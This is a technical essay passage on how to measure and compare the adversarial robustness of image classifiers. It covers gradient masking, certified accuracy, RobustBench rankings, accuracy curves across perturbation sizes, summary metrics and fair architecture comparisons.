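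Multi-step attacks should also reduce accuracy more than single-step ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack is a sign of gradient masking. Two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, had such a gap. Their papers reported 60.6% and 68.7% accuracy under attack, but both fell below 37% under AutoAttack.

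Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can pass all these checks and still be fragile. They consider it essential to design an adaptive attack, meaning one made for the particular defence.

### A failed network hidden in an average

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one of the three networks trained with ELLE on CIFAR-10 apparently had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack, but the average under PGD-50 was still 47.19%. The individual scores can be estimated from the means and standard deviations by assuming that two of the runs scored the same and the third did worse:

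| Attack | Mean ± standard deviation | Two better runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 47.1% | 3.3% |

The pattern is plausible because the estimates for the better runs level off, as they would for a healthy network. Each time the attack gets more steps, the worst run loses about five points, the kind of drop the doubling check is meant to detect, but the average drops by less than two. Even without the assumption, every run must have scored at least 37% under PGD-50, so PGD-50 overestimated the robustness of at least one network by more than 30 points.

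The average of 32.46% isn't representative of any of the three networks. Results for each run would have been more useful, and attacking a few hundred images with PGD-10 and PGD-50 would probably have been enough to identify the bad network.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof guarantees a correct answer under every permitted perturbation. It is a lower bound, because a proof method may fail on an image that is in fact robust:

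certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

Croce and Hein give both bounds for one MNIST network, which was trained to make such proofs possible. At ε = 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true accuracy against attacks of this size is known to within 64 of the 10,000 test images. The paper that introduced the network had reported 96.38% under attack, which would have left a gap of about three points.

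The CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmarks have no certified accuracy. For PGD training with weight averaging, the attacks alone show only that true robust accuracy is between 0% and 50.49%. A value near zero seems very unlikely, since years of stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of ordinary PGD-trained networks by only a few points. This judgement is based on experience with similar networks, so it is less reliable for a new kind of defence.

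The gap matters most when comparing networks. One network is provably more robust than another on a test set only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's attacked accuracy. No new attack can reduce a correct certified accuracy. A half-point lead under AutoAttack is far from such a proof, and a new attack could reverse it.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where they are possible. But in 2019 most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and those networks were usually much less robust than the best adversarially trained ones appeared to be. A proof also covers only the images that someone has checked, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a new photograph.

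### RobustBench and its critics

The top entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, in a copy saved in April 2026, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It was a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks in this ranking, published between 2018 and 2024, so the ranking may not reflect the newest methods.

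The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an already trained network of the same architecture. Under AutoAttack it reached 75.28%, apparently a gain of 1.6 points over the top entry. An adapted attack then replaced the operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar fall for MeanSparse, from 44.78% to 42.25%, which puts it below the leading entry's 42.66%. RobustBench ranks entries by their lowest accuracy under any accepted attack. This rule is sensible, but an entry that nobody has attacked individually keeps its AutoAttack score.

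Some studies weaken AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used 40 steps instead of 100, which gave accuracies about half a point above RobustBench's. It argues that comparisons remain fair because it used the same attack on every network. They are fair only if the weaker attack raises every network's accuracy by about the same amount, and half a point is as large as some of the leads in the FastAT benchmark.

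*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that AutoAttack is too strong for its purpose, because it leaves nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. That makes AutoAttack a poor way to rank those networks, but it doesn't make the low scores wrong. The study also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect. This matters for a system with a detector, but the usual test measures only whether the classifier errs within ε.

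*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which tests attacks. It gives each attack the same number of forward and backward passes, then compares the perturbations that attack finds with the smallest found by any tested attack. This can expose a weak attack, but there may be smaller harmful perturbations that none of the attacks found.

Pan and Yao are more concerned about the training data. They argue that some of the synthetic images may closely resemble the test images and inflate the scores. A stronger attack would not correct this, because the network could be truly robust on those test images and less robust on new ones.

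RobustBench's score also applies to only one kind of perturbation limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks under several norms and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Even within the L-infinity norm, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a failed attack can look like robustness when networks are tested at a single ε.

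## Accuracy at several perturbation sizes, read with clean accuracy

If a network gets 44% of test images right at 8/255, its accuracy at 4/255 could be anything from 44% up to its clean accuracy. Testing at several values of epsilon narrows this range and sometimes changes which of two networks looks better.

### The accuracy curve

For each test image x, let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, measured in the L-infinity norm. If the network already misclassifies the unaltered image, r(x) is 0. The accuracy curve is

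A(ε) = the share of test images with r(x) > ε

Suppose ten images have distances of 0, 1.5, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 14 and 20 pixel units. Nine of the distances are above 0, so A(0) is 90%. Eight are above 2, six are above 4, four are above 8 and one is above 16, so A(2) is 80%, A(4) is 60%, A(8) is 40% and A(16) is 10%.

A(0) is the clean accuracy, because only images that the network misclassifies unperturbed have a distance of 0. The curve never rises, because an image that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to 8 is also classified correctly under every perturbation up to 4.

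An attack can miss perturbations that would fool the network, so the measured accuracy curve lies on or above the true one. The measured curve can also rise as the perturbation size grows, which the true curve cannot. If measured accuracy is higher at 8/255 than at 4/255, the attack fooled the network on some image at 4/255 but failed on the same image at 8/255, even though the perturbation that worked at 4/255 was still allowed. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat any rise as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. FGSM produces such a rise on networks that have collapsed in single-step training. A weak attack can also produce a curve that falls smoothly, so a curve without a rise doesn't show that the attack is sound.

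Accuracy at large ε is useful for testing the attack. At ε = 255 the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so true accuracy is zero for any network that doesn't give every image the same label. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot until measured accuracy reaches zero.

### One network at many epsilons, or a new network for each

Papers also publish similar-looking plots of attacked accuracy against ε in which each point is a different network, rather than one network attacked at several ε. Shafahi and colleagues' ImageNet figure covers ε from 2 to 7, and each free-training point is a separate network trained and attacked at that ε, with an attack step size of 1. The line for m = 4 is the highest, and accuracy falls as ε grows.

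That line describes a training method, because its points come from different networks. Free training at m = 4 gave 43.40% attacked accuracy at ε = 2 and 31.82% at ε = 4, with a separate network trained for each ε. These results don't measure how the network trained at ε = 2 would do at ε = 4. It would probably score below 31.82%, because its training never included perturbations that large. The plot also has a line for ordinary training, which has no training epsilon. If Shafahi and colleagues used the same ordinary network throughout, that line is a true accuracy curve, unlike the others in the plot.

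A single network's accuracy never rises as ε grows. If a new network is trained at each ε, accuracy could rise because one training run went badly. The network trained at the larger ε would then be the better choice at both sizes, because it is at least as accurate at the smaller ε as at the larger.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, give both kinds of information in a grid. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and attacked each network at all six sizes. A row of the grid is one network's accuracy curve, while the diagonal contains the networks tested at their own training limit. (During training they drew a random ε between zero and the limit for each attack, so these networks saw small perturbations as well as large ones.)

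A grid needs only one training run per row, and testing takes little compute compared with training. Someone who has trained six networks for a plot like the one by Shafahi and colleagues could attack each network at all six sizes with little extra compute.

### Measuring a curve

For a network trained at 8/255, a reasonable set of test values is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16, each divided by 255. Accuracy below the training epsilon shows how well the network resists weaker attacks than it trained on, and accuracy above it shows how suddenly the network loses its robustness.

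The measurement then goes as follows.

1. Attack every test image separately at each ε, with step sizes and step counts that suit that ε.
2. Check the raw accuracies. If they rise anywhere, improve the attack and start again.
3. Carry successes over to larger limits, so that an image broken at 4 also counts as broken at 6, 8 and above.
4. Plot the result with clean accuracy at zero.

Step 1 matters because attack settings chosen for one ε can fail at another. Ten steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by 20 units, which is enough to cross the permitted range at ε = 8 (16 units wide) but not at ε = 16 (32 units wide). At ε = 1, a step of 2 always moves the value to the edge of the range, so the attack can't make fine adjustments.

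Kang and colleagues solve this by setting the step size to ε/√k for an attack with k steps. With their 50 steps, each step is about a seventh of ε, so the attack can travel about 7ε in total at any ε. Another option is to keep the step size fixed and take more steps. Carlini and colleagues say that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the permitted perturbation and inversely proportional to the step size, so an attack that needs 100 steps at 8/255 would need about 200 at 16/255. Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, adjusts to ε automatically because its initial step size is 2ε.

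The order of steps 2 and 3 also matters. Once successes have carried over, the curve cannot rise, so you can no longer use it to detect a failing attack.

Testing a fixed list of sizes gives only a few points. Searching for each image's distance directly gives a finer curve. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) did this by binary search in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. If an attack on an image succeeds at 16, the search tries 8. If the attack fails at 8, the search tries 12, and so on, halving the interval each time. Six attacks after the one at 16 narrow the distance down to a quarter of a pixel unit, whereas testing every quarter unit up to 16 would take 64 attacks. The search assumes that an attack which works at one limit also works at every larger one. FGSM sometimes violates this assumption, but this doesn't show in the curve, which falls smoothly anyway, so a few tests at fixed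 sizes are still worth running.

Minimum-norm attacks, such as FAB in AutoAttack, search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so a single run gives accuracy at every ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines several of these attacks and keeps the smallest perturbation found for each image. Its three versions use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. More passes can only lower the measured curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is below an established network's curve after 12,000, further passes can't raise it and the tester can stop. In the paper's example, one CIFAR-10 network's curve was below another's at every ε after a third of the full budget. But the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, so a better attack on that network could still change the comparison.

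### Where robustness ends

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show why tests above the training epsilon are useful. They plotted curves for networks trained at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Both curves change slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues think this could be overfitting to the training limit. Training may have moved the boundary between classes only far enough to put images just beyond the reach of the training attack.

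A change of slope isn't necessarily a fault, because the training objective only covers robustness up to ε. The change is a problem if ε was chosen arbitrarily, since someone who relies on the network then has no reason to expect attackers to stay within it. For most purposes, a network with 90% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.1 and 40% at 0.12 would be a worse choice than one with 88% and 80%, but it would score higher in a test at 0.1 alone.

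### Perturbations large enough to change the label

At every ε, a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the image's original label. If a perturbation turns a picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog, the prediction "dog" counts as wrong, even though a person would also label the picture a dog.

On CIFAR-10 this seems to become a concern somewhere above 16/255. Shafahi and colleagues attacked two networks trained at ε = 8/255, one with PGD-7 and one with free training, using 50 steps of size 2/255 at ε = 30/255. Many of the altered images looked like the class the network assigned to them. Random noise of the same size would probably leave most images recognisable, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Carlini and colleagues consider most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable at 51/255 (0.2 on the 0–1 scale).

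Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 54 units apart. At ε = 27, an attacker could therefore turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could label both correctly.

At 8/255, the original label is still correct for nearly all images, though Balaji and colleagues found some ambiguous ones. At 16/255 it is harder to say, and the only direct way to find out is to show people the altered images and ask what they see. Risse and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can decide which perturbations are small without considering the data. As far as they knew, no paper had given reasons for the standard values of ε.

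Kang and colleagues suggest two rules for choosing a range of ε. A network trained at the smallest ε should be about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary one. At the largest ε, attacks should either reduce accuracy substantially, even after adversarial training, or change images enough to confuse people. When they repeated their comparison with deliberately uneven ranges for different types of perturbation, two types of attack appeared stronger than they were.

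For ranking networks, however, a range of perturbation sizes that extends until people are confused is too wide. If one network scores 20% and another 5% at ε = 51 on CIFAR-10, the difference is weak evidence of which is better, because a good classifier should often change its answer under perturbations that large. Tests at such sizes are still worth running to check the attack.

### When two curves cross

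Here are two invented networks, both tested with the same attack:

| Test ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 76% | 60% | 35% | 8% |
| Model B | 83% | 73% | 62% | 44% | 17% |

Model A is more accurate on clean images and at 2/255, and model B is more accurate from 4/255 on. A leads by 3 points at 2/255 and trails by 2 at 4/255. If both accuracy curves are straight between those sizes, they cross three-fifths of the way along, at 3.2/255.

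The crossing point is less precise than it looks. If A's measured accuracy were one point lower at both sizes, the curves would cross at 2.8/255, and if it were one point higher, at 3.6/255. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but it is safer to say that the curves cross between 2/255 and 4/255.

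Curves can cross because each one records only how the distances r(x) are distributed. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with two boundaries that both separate a set of points perfectly. A wavy boundary lies slightly more than ε from every point, while a smooth one passes close to half of the points and far from the rest. At ε, the wavy boundary has an error rate of 0% and the smooth one 50%. At 2ε, the wavy boundary's error rate rises to 100%, while the smooth one's stays at 50%.

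They also prove that the ranking of two classifiers can change any number of times as ε varies. For any two disjoint sets of ε values, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every value in the first set and the other is better at every value in the second. Testing at one ε, or even at ten, therefore can't guarantee in general which classifier is better at other values. The proof doesn't establish how often networks trained in the usual ways behave like this.

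Risse and colleagues tested five small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional layers. They report error rates, and the table gives the corresponding accuracies under PGD. KW is a training method designed to make robustness provable, and the two MMR methods push the boundaries between classes away from the training images.

| Test ε | Ordinary | Adversarial training | KW | MMR with adversarial training | MMR-Universal |
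|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. All three sizes are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use, so a paper that reported only one could have supported quite different conclusions depending on the size. Of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one ε.

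These networks are small, not very accurate, and trained by different methods with different aims. At least one, which combines MMR with adversarial training, was trained with a limit of only 2/255, so 8/255 is far outside its training range. Larger networks trained at the same ε would probably change order less often.

Dong and colleagues tested 16 defences, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. Their clearest example compares two larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one trained with PGD by Mądry and colleagues and the other with TRADES. The PGD-trained network is more accurate on clean images (87.3% against 84.9%), but the TRADES network is more accurate under a multi-step attack at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%). TRADES is still ahead at 0.05, or about 13/255, but behind again at 0.15, or about 38/255.

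So these two curves cross at least twice. Dong and colleagues emphasise the later crossing and conclude that a comparison at one ε can't establish which defence is more robust. But the earlier crossing matters more in practice, because at 38/255 many of the attacked images may no longer show their original class. A straight line between the results at 0 and 8/255 puts the earlier crossing at about 1.8/255, and comparing clean accuracy with attacked accuracy is enough to show that it exists.

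Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, attacked several ImageNet networks with FGSM and measured how far accuracy fell. For extremely small ε, the drop was roughly A · ε^B, where A is a constant for each network and B was between 0.9 and 1.1, so doubling ε about doubled the drop. They attribute this to the many images for which the network's two highest scores are almost equal, so a tiny change can swap them.

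At ε = 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, every ImageNet network they studied had lost between 10 and 25 points. NASNet-A, which was not adversarially trained, lost fewer points than two networks that were. It also had the best clean accuracy, so it must have been more accurate than both at this ε. At larger sizes, the adversarially trained networks were far more robust. This reversal has limited practical meaning because a change of 0.2 is less than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The two adversarially trained networks had also trained on single-step attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues had found gave almost no robustness against multi-step ones, so the two networks' lead at larger sizes might disappear under a better attack.

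*Adversarial Frontiers* tested 30 robust networks on 1,000 images per dataset and ranked them by AutoAttack accuracy at different perturbation limits. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places as the L-infinity limit changed. On CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places under the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. Some of this movement probably means little, because networks with nearly equal accuracy can swap places because of a few images.

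*Adversarial Frontiers* shows only one pair of networks whose L-infinity curves cross beyond the usual test epsilon. At 4/255 on ImageNet, network I3 leads network I1 by 54.1% to 45.3%, but I1 is ahead at larger sizes. The paper's tables imply that other curves also cross somewhere. On CIFAR-10, network C4 leads network C6 by 67.9% to 66.7% at 8/255, but C6 has the larger area under its curve, so it must be ahead at some other sizes. Likewise, I1 trails I2 by 0.8 points at 4/255 but has a clearly larger area.

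Large differences at the standard ε therefore usually persist when ε changes, at least within a moderate range. Differences of one or two points, which are common near the top of rankings, often don't.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Researchers often want a single number to summarize a whole curve. Common choices are attacked accuracy at one ε, the drop from clean to attacked accuracy, the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, and the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the width of the ε interval gives the mean accuracy over that interval.

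Joining the points with straight lines gives model A a mean accuracy of 83% between 0 and 2/255 and 68% between 2/255 and 4/255, so its mean up to 4/255 is 75.5%. The table gives the other results and includes a classifier that labels every image "ship". Because the ten classes are equally common, this classifier is right on 10% of the images at every perturbation size.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always "ship" |
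|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 2/255 | 76% | 73% | 10% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 35% | 44% | 10% |
| Drop from clean at 2/255 | 14 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Ratio to clean at 2/255 | 84.4% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Mean accuracy, 0 to 4/255 | 75.5% | 72.8% | 10% |
| Mean accuracy, 0 to 8/255 | 61.5% | 62.9% | 10% |
| Mean divided by clean, 0 to 4/255 | 83.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Mean divided by clean, 0 to 8/255 | 68.3% | 75.8% | 100% |

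The useless classifier gets a perfect score on the drop, the ratio and the mean divided by clean accuracy. These measures describe how stable a network's correct answers are, and an attack can't change the answer of a classifier that always says "ship". They also favour model B at 2/255, although A is more accurate both with and without an attack, so A is the better choice for attacks of that size.

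The ratio is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. Dong and colleagues report its complement as the attack's success rate. The ratio can help explain why a network fails, but it can't replace the two accuracies.

The useless classifier, which always answers "ship", scores far below the others on both absolute accuracy and mean accuracy over these ranges. Absolute accuracy has a weakness at large ε, since at 16/255 model A scores only 8%, less than the useless classifier. So on a dataset with ten classes, when two networks both have attacked accuracies below 10%, the difference between them is a poor reason to prefer one.

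Whether A or B has the higher mean accuracy depends on where the interval ends. A's mean is higher when it ends at 4/255, and B's is higher when it ends at 8/255. The two means are equal when the interval ends at about 6.6/255. That is about twice the ε at which the curves cross, because B's higher accuracy above the crossing has to offset its lower accuracy below it.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the mean divided by clean accuracy as a general measure:

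R = (area under the curve from ε₀ to ε₁) / (A(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀))

With ε₀ = 0, A(ε₀) is clean accuracy. They divide by it to compare networks on datasets of different difficulty. If one network falls from 90% to 45% and another from 60% to 30%, both have lost half of their correct answers, although the drops are 45 and 30 points. They acknowledge that the measure can mislead when guessing gives different accuracies on different datasets, for example 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. The always-"ship" classifier shows that the problem also arises within one dataset.

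Kunhardt and colleagues used R to compare MNIST with CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three kinds of network 20 times each, without adversarial training, and attacked them with FGSM at sizes from 0 to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. The MNIST networks had higher R. This agrees with other findings on the two datasets, but the interval favours MNIST because most CIFAR-10 images are unrecognisable well before 0.3. Some of the CIFAR-10 curves also rise again at large ε, which a true curve of worst-case accuracy can't do. They attribute this to pixel values reaching their limits and accuracy returning to the level of guessing. They didn't study whether the ranking of defences changes with ε, and a measure that averages over the whole interval would hide such changes.

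*Adversarial Frontiers* avoids choosing an interval by integrating accuracy up to the perturbation size at which every image is misclassified. It then divides this area by the area for a hypothetical best defence, which matches the largest distance any tested network achieved on each image. The paper calls the result the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) and presents it as a ranking that needs no choice of ε.

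The full area equals the average of r(x) over all images. For the ten images with distances from 0 to 20, it is 7.25 pixel units. Since the DOI divides this average by the same number for every network, it ranks networks by the average size of the smallest harmful perturbation found. An image that fails only at 60 adds as much to the average as ten images that fail at 6. Much of the score can therefore come from sizes where the original label is doubtful, so the DOI still depends on a choice of ε, but the choice is no longer explicit. I3 leads I1 by almost nine points at 4/255 but by only 0.9 points in DOI (75.0% against 74.1%).

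The paper itself warns that an area doesn't show whether a network is more robust at small or large perturbations. Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean or median distance as the best single number for attacks without a limit. The median is the perturbation size at which the curve passes 50%, about 5.6/255 for model A and 6.7/255 for model B. Very large distances can't distort it, but it doesn't reflect the rest of the curve, and it is zero for any network with less than 50% clean accuracy.

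A short table of accuracies, for example at perturbation sizes 0, 2, 4, 8 and 12, takes up little more space than any of these summaries. Readers can work out the summaries from the table, but not the reverse.

### Weighing clean accuracy against attacked accuracy

When one network is better on clean images and another is better under attack, the choice depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of the inputs comes from an attacker with limit ε, and the rest are unaltered, then

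expected accuracy = (1 − p) · A(0) + p · A(ε)

The two networks are equally good at the break-even share

p = (lead on clean images) / (lead on clean images + lead under attack)

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 2 gave 91.45% clean accuracy and 33.92% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, while m = 8 gave 85.96% and 46.82%. The m = 2 model is 5.49 points better on clean inputs and the m = 8 model is 12.90 points better under attack, so their expected accuracies are equal when 5.49/(5.49 + 12.90), or about 30%, of inputs are attacked. If attackers send one input in ten, expected accuracy is 85.7% for m = 2 and 82.0% for m = 8. If they send half of the inputs, it is 62.7% for m = 2 and 66.4% for m = 8.

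The same calculation works for the other networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained. Ordinary training, with 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack, beats m = 2 as long as attackers send less than 9.5% of the inputs. Free training with m = 4 is never the best choice, because it beats m = 8 only when p is below 25% and m = 2 only when p is above 33%. PGD-7 training is the best of all when p is between 26% and 57%, for someone willing to train for seven times as long.

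These shares may seem high. Few systems receive a tenth of their inputs from attackers, so by this calculation ordinary training would often win. But it assumes that every error costs the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that an error an attacker has caused can matter more or less than an error on an ordinary input, and that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are rare and cheap. If an error under attack costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share between two networks satisfies

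c · p / (1 − p) = (lead on clean images) / (lead under attack)

With c = 10, the break-even share between m = 2 and m = 8 falls from 30% to about 4%.

For models A and B, the better choice also depends on the size of the attack. A leads by 7 points on clean images. Up to the crossing at 3.2/255, A is also at least as accurate as B under attack, so it is the better choice whatever share of the inputs is attacked. At 4/255, B leads by 2 points under attack, so B is the better choice only if attackers send more than 78% of the inputs. At 8/255, B leads by 9 points and the break-even share falls to 44%.

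If attacks come in different sizes, one can replace A(ε) with an average over those sizes. Mean accuracy from 0 to 8/255 is the average for attackers whose limits are spread evenly over that range. That is an odd assumption, since an attacker who can use 8/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255. Someone who expects mostly strong attacks should give the larger sizes more weight.

The break-even shares are uncertain because the attacked accuracies are only upper bounds. If a better attack lowered the accuracy of both free-trained networks by the same amount, the break-even share between them would stay at 30%. Ordinary training already has zero accuracy under attack, so a stronger attack could only shift a comparison in its favor. If the attacked accuracy for m = 2 fell by five points, its break-even share against ordinary training would rise from 9.5% to 11%.

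The formula also treats p as fixed and the attacked images as a random sample. Real attackers may choose the images on which the network is weakest, and they may attack more often once their attacks succeed. Either behavior would make robustness worth more than the formula implies, by an amount that no test on a fixed set of images can measure.

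## Comparing architectures trained at the same budget

A network's architecture consists of its layers, their widths and how they connect. Training then sets the weights. The claim that architecture A is more robust than architecture B is usually based on the accuracy under attack of one trained network of each. But the claim attributes the difference to the architecture, so if it is right, we should expect A to do better again if both were retrained.

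### What has to be equal

A difference in accuracy between two networks can be attributed to their architectures only if nothing else could have caused it. Both networks must be trained on the same images with the same epsilon and procedure, and tested with the same attack, which must be strong enough for both. They should be similar in size and compute, and their settings should suit both equally well.

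The training epsilon alone can produce differences as large as those between architectures. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, trained the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet with fast training at three limits:

| Training ε | Clean | PGD-10, ε = 2 | PGD-10, ε = 4 | PGD-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60.0% | 43.1% | 25.3% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 42.7% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| 7.5 | 49.8% | 36.9% | 27.0% | 13.9% |

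If the first two rows came from different architectures, the second would look twice as robust at ε = 8.

"Comparable size" can mean a similar number of weights or a similar amount of computation, and networks that match on one can differ on the other. Peng and colleagues designed RobArch-S to have about as many weights as a ResNet-50, roughly 26 million. But Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) report in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that it needs 6.3 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for a ResNet-50. Ignoring size altogether is worse. When Peng and colleagues enlarged the filters throughout a ResNet-50 from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, accuracy at ε = 4 rose from 30.43% to 34.67%, but the number of weights tripled, so the gain can't be attributed to filter size alone.

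A learning rate that works for one architecture may work badly for another, so the same procedure may not suit both networks. Training both with the same settings shows which does better under those settings. Tuning each one separately shows which does best after a given amount of tuning, though researchers may well tune their own design more. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give different answers.

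### Deeper ResNets with free training

Shafahi and colleagues compared ResNets of three depths, with the number in each model's name giving its layer count. They trained all three on ImageNet using the free procedure with m = 4 and ε = 4, then tested them against the same attacks at ε = 4.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.21% | 32.77% | 31.82% | 1 |
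| ResNet-101 | 63.34% | 35.39% | 34.33% | about 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.45% | 36.99% | 35.99% | about 2.4 |

This comparison is fairly well controlled, because the networks belong to one family and the same settings probably suit all of them. Going from 50 to 152 layers raises accuracy by 4.2 points on both clean and attacked images. Going from 101 to 152 layers adds less than going from 50 to 101, especially on clean images.

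Training time isn't equal, though, and Shafahi and colleagues did not run free training on a ResNet-50 for 2.4 times as long. But their PGD-2 ResNet-50, which took 3.46 times as long to train as the free-trained one, came within 0.4 points of the free-trained ResNet-152 on both measures. Switching from free training to PGD-2 therefore improved the results about as much as tripling the depth. Anyone comparing those two networks without knowing how they were trained would conclude that depth makes no difference.

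Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose together here, which fits an older result from Cubuk and colleagues. They used an automatic search to build tens of thousands of architectures and found that accuracy under attack correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with model size. Size can still matter within one family, as it does for these ResNets.

### Changing one part at a time

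Peng and colleagues wanted to know which parts of an architecture make it robust. They trained over 150 networks on ImageNet, most of them variations on ResNet-50 with about the same number of weights. To afford this they used fast training for 15 epochs at a training ε of 5, and tested with PGD-10 on all 50,000 validation images. They then kept the changes that worked in combination:

| Network, each row adding to the last | Clean | PGD-10, ε = 4 |
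|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| More layers in the early and middle stages, fewer in the last | 57.35% | 33.33% |
| Filters split into two groups | 57.98% | 33.94% |
| Wider first layer, image shrunk later | 57.82% | 34.86% |
| Channels rescaled using the whole image | 60.57% | 36.61% |
| Smooth activation function (SiLU) | 62.04% | 39.48% |
| One normalisation layer fewer per block (RobArch-S) | 62.27% | 39.88% |

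An activation function is the simple non-linear rule that a network applies between its layers. The usual one, ReLU, has a kink at zero. Replacing it with SiLU, which has no kink, adds almost three points here without adding any weights.

The gains do not add up. Three changes to layer widths each raised attacked accuracy, to between 31.3% and 32.1%, but all three together gave only 31.0%. Also putting SiLU into the channel-rescaling parts helped a plain ResNet-50 but lowered the improved network's accuracy by 1.2 points. So a claim like "SiLU makes networks more robust" has been shown only for the networks tested.

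Peng and colleagues used fast training only as a quick indicator, so they retrained ResNet-50, RobArch-S, and a randomly chosen intermediate design with standard multi-step training.

| Network | Fast training, PGD-10 | Standard training, PGD-10 | Standard training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43% | 39.66% | 34.96% |
| Intermediate design | 36.61% | 45.67% | 41.44% |
| RobArch-S | 39.88% | 48.19% | 44.14% |

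The architectures rank in the same order under fast and standard training, and the gaps between them are similar. Under the same attack, the gaps are 6.2 and 3.3 points with fast training and 6.0 and 2.5 with standard training. This is some evidence that fast training can identify large differences between related designs. It is little evidence about designs half a point apart, or about networks very different from a ResNet.

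### When fast training fails on one of the architectures

Single-step training sometimes collapses, which can make this way of ranking architectures misleading. If training collapses for architecture A but not for B, B ranks higher, even if A would have been more robust than B after multi-step training.

This isn't a hypothetical worry. Peng and colleagues varied the size of the filters in the first layer of a ResNet-50 and left everything else alone:

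| First-layer filter | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 38.93% | 0.46% | 0.55% | 0.30% |
| 5 × 5 | 59.59% | 0.38% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 7 × 7 (standard) | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 9 × 9 | 55.75% | 43.00% | 31.19% | 13.63% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the two failures to overfitting to FGSM. The 5 × 5 network shows the typical signs, with the best clean accuracy of the four and almost no accuracy under PGD. Small filters alone do not seem to destroy robustness, since two other first layers, which cut the image into separate patches of 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 pixels, reached 31.68% and 31.91% at ε = 4. With multi-step training, the 5 × 5 network would probably score close to its neighbours, but it wasn't among the networks that got standard training.

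The same problem may affect their advice to make a network deeper and narrower until catastrophic overfitting sets in. That could well be where fast training starts to fail rather than where extra depth stops helping.

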